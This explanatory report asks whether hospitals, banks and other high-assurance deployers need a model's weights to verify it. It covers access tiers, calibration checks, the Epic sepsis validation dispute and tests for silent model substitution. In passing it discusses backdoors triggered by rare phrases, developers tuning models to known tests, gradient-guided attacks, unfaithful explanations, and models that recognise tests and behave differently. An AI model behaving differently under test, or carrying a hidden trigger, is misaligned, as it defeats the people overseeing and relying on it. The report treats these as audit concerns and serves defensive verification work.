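# Do high-assurance deployers need model weights, and which access tiers would suffice?

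## What deployers must verify and what access to a model means

Organisations can get access to an advanced AI model in two ways. With an open-weight model, anyone may download and run the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model together with some code. A closed model stays on its provider's computers, and customers send it text over the internet and receive text back. The strongest models are mostly closed. This hardly matters to a customer who wants help drafting emails, but it matters more to high-assurance deployers, such as hospitals, banks and armed forces, which use a model in their own operations and answer for the results. In these organisations, a wrong answer can kill people, compromise security or lose large sums, and the people in charge want evidence beyond the vendor's word.

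Almost any thorough test of a model requires computing with its weights, but to get the result, these deployers do not necessarily need custody of the weights, that is, a copy of their own. The provider can run the computation on its own copy and send back the answer.

A hypothetical hospital receives several hundred referral letters a day from family doctors. A closed model labels each letter "urgent" or "routine". Urgent letters go to a consultant the same day, and the rest join a queue. If the model labels a letter about a probable cancer as routine, the patient waits for weeks, and quite possibly nobody notices why.

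### One use, one configuration, every day

The hospital's question is narrower than the one outside auditors usually ask. An auditor of a leading model may want to know whether the model, in general, could help someone build a weapon or tends to deceive people. The hospital wants to know whether this model, with this prompt and these settings, sorts the hospital's letters well enough, and it needs the answer to stay true next month. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, separates the model, which is the trained artefact, from the system, which adds an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Auditors mostly examine the model, but the hospital depends on the system, and one model can sit inside many systems with quite different risks.

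There is evidence that a model's general results are a poor guide to its performance in a particular use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous position paper, cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the model's ability. The paper concludes that permission to deploy a model should cover a single use, and that the deployment should then be monitored and the permission revocable. It adds that inspecting the model's internals is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the deployment.

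That seems right about permission, but it settles less about evidence. The same paper reports a clinical case with a 53-point gap between the hazard information researchers could detect inside a model and what the model's outputs reflected. The paper takes this as a sign that understanding a model need not improve its behaviour. A hospital might instead conclude that the model's internals are worth monitoring, because they can contain a warning that the answer omits.

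Owning the surrounding records does give deployers one advantage over outsiders. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) imagines a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the record of the assistant's actions. The provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who arrives afterwards may see only outputs, and has to guess at the cause by building a substitute model. The paper calls the firm's position "grey-box", though the firm sees nothing of the model's internals. This discussion uses the more common term, "black-box", for the firm's access to the model, and treats its good records of everything around the model separately. The hospital starts with the same kind of access and records.

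### One letter through the model

Suppose a letter begins "This 54-year-old woman has noticed a lump". Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights and passes the results on. The weights are the same for every letter, but the intermediate results, called activations, differ. For every token, each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand of these numbers.

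From the last activations the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token it might produce next. Pretend that only two tokens are in play, and that "urgent" has a logit of 2.0 and "routine" a logit of 1.0. To get probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(urgent) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) ≈ 0.73

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that figure, about −0.31. The software then picks a token, and the hospital sees the word "urgent". It would see the same word if the probability were 0.999.

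Suppose a consultant confirms that the letter was urgent. A common measure of the model's error is the loss L = −log p(urgent), here 0.31. A gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change somewhere in the calculation. For the "urgent" logit it is p − 1, or about −0.27, so a slight rise in that logit lowers the loss at a rate of 0.27 per unit. Applying the chain rule back through the layers gives a gradient for every weight and for the numbers that represent the letter's words. Gradients on the words show where a small edit would most change the answer, which is useful to attackers and to anyone testing for attacks. Gradients on the weights make fine-tuning possible. The trainer moves each weight against its gradient, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats this over many letters until the model behaves differently.

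All of these computations use the weights, but if the provider's machine returns the activations for a letter, the hospital can train its own detector on them without seeing the weights.

### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against relying on outputs. It defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as token probabilities or certain activations. White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. The paper also defines outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results.

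Their first objection to black-box testing is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Testers must guess which ones matter, and their guesses will miss the same failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. Outputs also don't show which component produced them. If the hospital submits a letter about self-harm and gets a refusal, it cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. A developer who knows the test can tune the model's answers to it without fixing the fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations are often unfaithful to how they reached the answer.

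A tester with access to a model's internals can follow gradients to a damaging input instead of searching blindly. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues also describe a way to gather evidence that a fault is absent, which outputs alone rarely provide. For example, if no classifier can recover users' politics from a model's activations, that is better evidence that the model doesn't pander to their politics than any number of acceptable replies. The hospital could run the same test for patients' postcodes.

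Casper and colleagues say that none of this requires handing over the weights. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any white-box process through an interface but cannot copy the parameters. Their comparison of techniques by access level lists gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning as possible under this arrangement. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. Reviews of training data, source code and methods need outside-the-box access, which access to the model's internals does not provide. Casper and colleagues also propose letting auditors develop tests on a mock model for the developer to run on the real one. Sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could leak enough for an outsider to reconstruct the parameters. So, on their account, banning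 weight sharing is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a model secret, and designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum. They point out that its results are faithful to how the system behaves and that it poses fewer risks to the provider. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access to a model's internals adds in practice. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks while varying the access, the number of queries and the size of the network.

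In estimates of the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the network was large enough to use them. In lie detection on four language models, access to one internal layer helped more than extra transcripts. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added almost nothing on average.

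This suggests that the hospital should send more letters if it wants to know whether the model under-rates those from one group of patients. If it suspects that answers misrepresent what the model has computed, a single layer of activations may be as useful as thousands of extra transcripts. But the best-equipped detectors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the training data, and more access sometimes made detection worse. Goyal and colleagues also left access to weights and training data to future work, so their results do not measure what custody would add.

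### Three access levels, and a disagreement about weights

A deployer that wants more than a model's text output needs a way to specify the access it wants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, partly to specify the "appropriate" evaluator access that a European code calls for. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to study it. Hurel and colleagues adopted the levels a few months later and changed the contents of some.

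| Level | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning traces, earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off; minimal information | Final outputs and refusal patterns; basic documentation |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning on custom data, filter responses; substantial information | Adds logits, raw reasoning traces, selected activations, fine-tuning; fuller documentation |
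| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to filters; comprehensive information | Adds full read and write access to the weights, with architecture, activations, gradients and training data |

The important difference is in the last row. In Charnock and colleagues' version, a provider can grant AL3 without the weights leaving its control, while the RUSI version includes access to the weights themselves. Reading or changing weights inside a provider's facility is still less than taking a copy, but a cautious provider may miss that distinction when a hospital asks for "AL3". The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) adds to the confusion by classing activations and gradients as grey-box and reserving "white-box" for full weights, training data and the training process.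 A deployer would do better to name the quantities it wants, such as log-probabilities or the activations at a given layer, than to name a level.

These levels suit outside evaluators better than they suit the hospital. Charnock and colleagues set at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and more for AL3. That is ample for an evaluation before release but of little use to a deployer that needs the same signal every day for years. Charnock and colleagues judged that the leading companies could provide AL2, but they reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model.

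### When a task needs custody

The literature sorts access by depth. A deployer deciding whether to insist on a copy of the weights needs a different test, and the one below is original analysis rather than an established standard. A verification task needs custody only if running the computation elsewhere fails for at least one of four reasons:

1. The deployer cannot trust the result.
2. The provider will not allow the computation.
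3. The output would leak too much.
4. The provider may change or withdraw the service.

A failure on this list is necessary to justify custody of the weights, but it isn't sufficient, because a less demanding measure may fix it.

Goyal and colleagues' remaining experiment concerned a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. A detector that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however much data it had, so a deployer who sees only that prediction has good reason to worry about trusting the developer. But some remedies don't require the deployer to hold the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI systems, describes ways to prove which version of a model is running. One is attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the code inside a protected machine.

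Providers often refuse deeper access for commercial rather than technical reasons. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a closed model cannot support research into a model's mechanisms, but it defines a closed model as one that returns only text. The obstacle to that research is the narrow interface, which a provider could quickly widen.

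If a provider withholds a set of activations because they would reveal too much, it has more reason to withhold the weights, which would reveal even more. The same applies to many other refusals. For example, a company that will not return log-probabilities is unlikely to release the whole model. In such cases, the deployer may have a sound argument for holding the weights but no prospect of getting them. Its practical choices are to have the provider run the analysis and return only a score, or to use an open-weight model.

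Model changes and withdrawals are a different problem because they can undermine a deployer's checks even when the provider is honest and helpful. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of how well OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised prime numbers, in which results shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let customers fix an exact version, promised to keep it available and backed that promise with assurances. A copy of the weights solves this problem almost completely if the deployer also keeps the surrounding software and hardware unchanged, but a contract might solve enough of it.

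A richer interface would meet some of the hospital's needs but not others. Suppose the hospital wants the probability behind each "routine" label so that a consultant can read the doubtful letters. If the interface returns only words, the provider is withholding the probabilities, which a hosted service can supply in a log-probability field. But if the hospital has spent six months checking the model against its consultants' judgments and the provider announces that it will retire the model in the autumn, adding fields to the interface will not keep the model available.

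## Checking accuracy and calibration from outputs

A hospital that has spent six months comparing a model's labels for letters with its consultants' judgments can use those records to calculate how often the model is correct. If each label comes with a confidence, such as 0.9, the hospital can also check the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Both checks use only the model's outputs and the consultants' judgments, so having the weights wouldn't change the results.

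### Measuring calibration

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 letters, and the model gives only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Letters | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of letters × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each group. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Both points here fall below it, so the model is overconfident. Real confidence scores take many values, and analysts usually sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the letters:

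ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of letters in bin b and N is the total. The hospital's figure is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, so the model's confidence is off by seven percentage points on average.

A low ECE can hide a useless score. The model got 780 of the 1,000 letters right. If it had attached a confidence of 0.78 to every letter, its ECE would be zero, and the consultants would have no idea which letters to read. The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one:

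Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.156, and the one that always reports 0.78 confidence scores 0.172, even though it is perfectly calibrated. The difference is clearer in AUROC, which here measures how well confidence ranks correct labels above wrong ones. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the other.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared commercial models that are now a generation or more old. Claude Opus 4.5 and the "Low" configuration of GPT-5 both answered about 75% of questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 0.141 and 0.078, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 55% accuracy, had an error of 0.344, and a human tester had the lowest error of all.

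The hospital also needs to split its results by type of mistake, because none of these formulas distinguishes a harmless letter marked "urgent" from a cancer marked "routine". The 220 errors in the table could be of either kind. A separate reliability diagram for the letters marked "routine" would show how often that label is wrong at each confidence level.

### Where the confidence comes from

The hospital can get a confidence score in three ways. It can prompt the model to output a probability along with its label. It can run the same letter several times and count how often the runs produce the same label. Or it can read the label's log-probability, if the interface returns one.

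For a model that answers in one token without reasoning first, agreement across runs and log-probability measure nearly the same thing. If the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, the share of runs that produce "urgent" approaches the probability of "urgent" with more runs. One call that returns the log-probability gives that probability exactly, but sampling only estimates it. If the true probability is 0.9, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.09, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 900 runs.

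Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, change the comparison. The log-probability of the final label reflects how firmly the label follows from one particular piece of working. If the working ends with "so this letter is urgent", the label that follows will have a probability close to 1, even if another run would have reasoned its way to "routine". The hospital wants the average over all the workings the model might produce:

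p(urgent | letter) = Σ_r p(r | letter) × p(urgent | letter, r)

Here r is one possible chain of reasoning. A deployer can estimate this average by repeating the whole run, but not from a single log-probability on the final label. So the lack of a log-probability field for a reasoning model matters less than it may seem.

Log-probabilities are often unavailable. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no log-probabilities. Developers can get log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only by switching off reasoning, the feature that many customers are paying for. Requests with reasoning also lose the temperature setting, which controls how much the answers vary between runs.

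Google seems to have gone further. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither of Google's two interfaces returned log-probabilities for those models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply said this was intended for all the 3.X models. Log-probabilities can reveal something about a model's architecture, which gives providers one reason to withhold them.

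### How well each source works

Published comparisons disagree about which source of confidence is best, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that one reason is the prompt used when reading token probabilities. They tested five small open-weight models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. For each question, they fixed the model's answer and its stated confidence, then read the probability of that same answer after different prompts. Token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of only 0.57 after a bare question, but 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.70, which was better than token probabilities after the bare question but worse than them after the original prompt.

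The average token score also rose from 0.15 to 0.73 between those two prompts, which turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction in the prompt. The effect persisted in models of up to 72 billion parameters. A hospital that uses log-probabilities should therefore check them with the exact prompt it uses on the ward, and again whenever someone edits it.

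Stated confidence also had weaknesses. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked the model to rate it, the ratings barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they favoured the model's own mistakes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than raw probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. It appears to be worse in reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, state their confidence poorly, and that this stated confidence usually does worse than their token probabilities.

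A deployer can measure agreement between runs through any interface that returns text, but agreement shows only consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran three Claude models ten times each on 48 graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4.7's runs agreed with one another 94% of the time on average, but its majority answer was right only 58% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.35. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate, at 63%, and its agreement tracked correctness more closely. The sample is small, and referral letters may well be easier than these questions. Still, a hospital should not assume that a label is safe to use because ten runs agree on it, or that a stronger model's agreement is more trustworthy.

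A deployer can combine a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the probability of each possible next digit after the model starts its confidence score with "0." If "9" has a probability of 0.6 and "5" has 0.4, the method takes the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.95 and 0.55, and weights them by probability to get 0.79. This captures some of the uncertainty that a stated "0.9" leaves out, but it requires access to the logits.

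The same paper tested a method that uses only the models' text output, in which several runs vote on the answer and the confidence is the average stated by the runs that gave the winning answer. Before calibration training, the method's calibration error was 0.18 on questions like those used in the training and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Training cut these errors to 0.10 and 0.18. A deployer could get that improvement only if it can fine-tune the model, and even then the error on unfamiliar questions was no lower than the error on familiar ones before training.

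### Correcting the confidence

A deployer can often correct poor calibration without changing the model. In the hospital's test, a reported 0.95 corresponded to an observed rate of 0.90, and a reported 0.70 to 0.60. The hospital can replace the reported figures with the observed ones. The calibration error should then be close to zero on new letters from the same mix.

With more than two levels of confidence, analysts fit a curve. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, chosen to fit the observed results. If T is 2, the logits of 2.0 and 1.0 in the earlier example become 1.0 and 0.5, and the probability of "urgent" falls from 0.73 to 0.62. Log-probabilities are enough for this, because only the differences between logits matter. With two labels, the hospital can also convert a stated confidence c into a logit difference, ln(c / (1 − c)), and divide that by T.

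A single temperature would not correct the model in the table, however, because its high-confidence group needs a T of about 1.3 and its low-confidence group about 2.1. Platt scaling can correct both groups at once because it adds a second constant, which shifts the curve as well as stretching it. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps instead of assuming a particular curve, which takes more data. All three methods need only a list of scores and a record of which answers were right. The hospital should fit the correction on one set of letters, check it on another, and repeat both steps when the provider changes the model.

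Recalibration does not change the ranking of the letters, except where it creates ties. In the worked example, it lowers the Brier score only from 0.156 to 0.150, and AUROC stays at 0.71. If the model gives the letter for a missed cancer the same score as the letter for a sore knee, recalibrating the scores cannot separate them.

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the hospital runs 999 letters with known answers through the model ten times each. It scores each letter by the share of runs that disagreed with the consultant, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a 95% guarantee, it takes the 950th score, because 950 is 95% of 999 + 1. If that score is 0.8, the hospital keeps any label that at least two of the ten runs produce for a new letter. A letter with nine votes for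 "urgent" and one for "routine" gets the single label "urgent". If the votes split seven to three, the hospital keeps both labels and a consultant reads the letter.

The guarantee holds if the new letter comes from the same mix as the 999. Its score is then equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it falls at or below the 950th at least 95% of the time. The guarantee doesn't require a good model, but a bad one keeps both labels more often, which leaves the consultants with more to read.

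Earlier conformal methods for language models often built their scores from logits, which many interfaces withhold. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) instead ranks the answers from repeated runs. Its method works through ordinary commercial interfaces, as long as software can reduce differently worded answers to a standard form. This is trivial when the answer is one of two labels but could be difficult when it is a free-text summary of a patient's history.

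The 95% guarantee covers all letters together, so if only one letter in twenty is urgent, a system that called every letter "routine" would satisfy it. The hospital can avoid this by calculating the cut-off from urgent letters alone. With 199 urgent letters, it would use the 190th score, and at least 95% of future urgent letters would then have the label "urgent" in their set.

### How many clean cases are enough

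Many high-assurance deployers want a failure rate far below 5%. Suppose the hospital tests n independent letters and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 test cases with no failures. If one case fails, the total required rises to about 47,000.

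At 300 letters a day, the hospital could collect 30,000 in 100 days, though its consultants would have to judge every one. But the hospital mostly cares about urgent letters that the model marks "routine". If one letter in twenty is urgent, the hospital would need 600,000 letters to find 30,000 urgent ones. Collecting that many would take about five and a half years, and the provider will probably have retired the model by then.

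The cases must also be independent. Running one letter ten times does not produce ten cases, and fifty letters written from one surgery's template may count as far fewer than fifty independent cases.

Deeper access would relieve only part of this burden. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities let testers estimate a model's performance directly instead of inferring it from samples. For example, if a model that answers without reasoning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of marking a particular letter "routine", testers can read that chance from one log-probability, while sampling might take thousands of runs. But the hospital would still have to find the letters the model gets wrong.

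The 3/n bound applies only to letters from the same mix as the test. Suppose the model errs on 0.1% of ordinary letters and 10% of letters about an unusual condition. If the unusual letters make up 1% of the total, the overall error rate is about 0.2%. If a neighbouring clinic closes and their share rises to 5%, the same model's error rate triples to about 0.6%.

A test can miss rare inputs. If a certain kind of letter arrives once in 50,000, there is a 55% chance that a test of 30,000 letters contains none. The model could fail on every such letter and still meet the one-in-10,000 target, with all the harm falling on one small group of patients. The hospital can reduce this risk by collecting or writing extra letters about conditions it knows to be dangerous, but this doesn't cover dangers it hasn't thought of.

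A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them undermines the result more seriously, because its behaviour in tests no longer represents its behaviour in use. Outputs alone are weak evidence that a model does not do this. The hospital's best output-based defence is to run the model on live letters in their usual format, without using its outputs, while staff keep sorting the post themselves.

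### The Epic sepsis model

An American hospital has used outputs in this way to refute a vendor's claim. The software company Epic Systems sells a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from patients' electronic records and calculates a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it in 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the model's first independent validation.

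Researchers in Michigan compared the scores Epic's model gave in 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 with what happened to the patients, of whom 2,552 developed sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare put the Michigan figure at 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. The researchers' plots also showed that the model was poorly calibrated.

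Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold and skipped necessary tuning. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and the choice of threshold does not affect AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators could see its full formula and inputs. That seems a fair correction, but it strengthens the case for output testing. The researchers needed recorded scores and patient outcomes to get their result, and they could not have learned the outcomes from the formula.

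The dispute was largely about what to count as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to a hospital, but did not think its analysis was wrong. Having the model's weights would not settle a disagreement over definitions.

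Later studies mostly supported Michigan's findings. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of the model in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. One of the three studies examined why performance varied across nine hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the hospital-level figures that Patel and colleagues obtained, the model's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely above chance, at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis. It was 0.72 at a hospital where 4% had sepsis. A vendor's average, even if honestly reported, could therefore overstate how well the model works at hospitals where sepsis is common.

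Epic released a second version in 2022, which customers can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it performed better than the original at every site. The researchers could test it in much the same way as the original formula, even though it combines many decision trees and is far more complex. An editorial published with the 2021 study had warned that more complex models might be impossible to validate locally.

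The new figures also show why each hospital needs its own test. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met its criteria before the model could produce a reliable score, because they had no blood count in their first hour. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

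Wong and colleagues warn that their accuracy figures may be too high. The model was already sending alerts during the study, which could prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study counted a case as sepsis only if those orders existed. In the hospital that sorts referral letters, the model can also distort the error count. A letter marked "routine" waits in the queue, and if the patient dies or goes elsewhere, the mistake may never be counted. To measure those mistakes, the hospital has to give its consultants a random sample of the "routine" letters on the day they arrive.

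## Confirming that the model in use is the model that was tested

A hospital's test results apply only to the configuration it tested, which includes the model's weights, their numerical precision, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every letter) and the filters. If the provider changes any of these, the new system may well be better, but nobody has measured its performance on the hospital's letters, and the consultants are relying on a calibration curve fitted to the old one.

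Small changes matter most for borderline letters. Suppose "urgent" has a logit of 1.52 and "routine" 1.48. If the provider starts storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, rounding moves every logit a little, and the label changes if "routine" gains 0.05 relative to "urgent". An extra sentence in the system prompt can do the same, and a new filter might block letters about self-harm that the model used to label. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways a provider can save money without the customer being able to tell from the reply, such as skipping layers, shortening the context window, cutting the reasoning budget or reusing an old answer to a similar request.

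### Hashes and signatures

A deployer with its own copy of the weights can check that they are exactly the ones it tested. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same digest. The hospital records the digest of the weights when testing begins, then recomputes it and compares the two each time its server loads the model.

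Large models come as many files, so the developer publishes a manifest listing each file with its digest and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the manifest and that nobody has altered it since. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that does this for models of any format or size. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the tool checks a signature against the identity the user expects, so it rejects a valid signature from anyone else.

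A valid signature is not evidence that a model behaves well, because a developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor and the signature will still verify. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose attaching signed claims about training data, code and test results to a model's digest, and quarantining models that lack enough evidence. They accept that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. The signed claims could also be false, since a signature only establishes who made them.

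Hashing the weights also misses changes made elsewhere. Some serving software can lower a model's precision while loading it, without changing the file on disk. The hospital therefore also needs digests of its system prompt, filters, settings and serving software.

A customer of a closed model has no files to hash. The provider could publish a digest of its files, but without hardware attestation, the customer would have to trust the provider that the server had loaded them.

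### A small two-sample test

The hospital can still compare the model's current outputs with its past ones. Suppose that during testing the hospital ran one borderline letter through the model ten times and got nine "urgent" labels and one "routine". Today, ten runs give three "urgent" and seven "routine". A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.

One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which here needs only the rate at which pairs of labels match:

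MMD = match rate among old runs + match rate among new runs − 2 × match rate between old and new

Of the 90 ordered pairs of different old runs, 72 match, or 0.80. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different new runs, 48 match, or 0.53. Of the 100 pairs of one old run and one new run, 34 match, or 0.34. The MMD is therefore 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65. It would average zero if the model had not changed.

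To find out whether 0.65 is unusual, the hospital pools the 20 labels, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the MMD. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 3,652 give an MMD at least this large, so the p-value is about 0.02. At the usual 5% threshold, the hospital would conclude that something had changed but would not know what. If it ran the test every day at that threshold, it could get as many as 18 false alarms a year, so it would want a stricter threshold and more letters.

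### Detecting substitution from text

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this method to longer texts by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes included lower precision and watermarking. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

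They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies used to serve four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, some by as much as if the company had substituted a different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any practice that changes the outputs.

Honest providers also choose different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties, so a deviation isn't proof of cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for these choices. It scores each reply by how improbable it is under the claimed model, adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still unusually improbable. An audit takes 200 requests and a few minutes on a graphics processor, and costs at most 16 cents in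 API fees. The false-alarm rate was 6.9% or lower at each of 26 honest endpoints. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted and recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected the 10% substitution in the two settings where the researchers compared the tests.

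This tolerance suits a customer checking whether the bill is accurate, but the hospital wants to know whether anything has changed. Mei and colleagues counted some 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model as legitimate, and endpoints using a 4-bit format passed on short replies. Closely related models also went undetected. On long replies, the test caught one deployment of the claimed model's previous release at most 7% of the time, even when that deployment answered a quarter of 400 requests.

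The test also requires the claimed model's weights to score the replies, so it works for open-weight models that somebody else hosts. A hospital that buys a closed model through a reseller can compare the reseller's interface with the developer's own. *KBF* (2026) describes a test of this kind that detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, although with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. If the developer changes its own model, both interfaces may change together, and the hospital would then have only its earlier outputs to compare against.

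### Watching for changes over time

Log-probabilities make this kind of monitoring more sensitive, because they can shift before the chosen word changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested a single token of output and compared the average log-probability of each candidate token over time. Averaging is necessary because the values usually vary even when the model hasn't changed. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning and cost a thousandth as much as earlier ones. But OpenAI and Google often withhold log-probabilities for their newest models.

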